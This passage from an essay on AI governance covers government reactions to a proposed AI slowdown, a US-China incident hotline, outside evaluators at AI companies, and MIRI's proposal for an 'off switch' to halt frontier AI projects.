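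Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. This reaction is understandable, since Amodei supports restricting chip exports to China. Such restrictions could protect the American lead and give companies more room to slow down, but could also make China less willing to cooperate.

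Governments still made some progress. The United States set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and the White House published a voluntary accord with leading companies that recommended steps similar to outside evaluation. The hotline resembles an early stage of MIRI's proposed path, in which the two governments first open secure channels and share information, then test ways to check each other's promises, and only later agree to binding limits.

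By November, Amodei reported that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz says that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company determined to mislead the public could write a risk report that satisfied the law but revealed little. The evaluators, the accord and the hotline don't limit how capable a system a company may build, so together they still fall far short of a halt.

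The most practical proposal for now may be what MIRI calls an "off switch", the ability to shut down frontier AI projects quickly if governments decide to. Governments would have to know where the chips are, move advanced work into a limited number of monitored places, and settle in advance who gives the order. People who doubt that a long halt is wise can still support an off switch. In *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), for example, Bayesian Investor strongly agrees with building one but partly disagrees with halting for a long time.

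An off switch could make a future halt much more likely to work, even if few governments want to halt today. Suppose a serious incident persuades them to act when a dangerous system is six months away. If they have no off switch and need two years to find the chips, they will be eighteen months too late.
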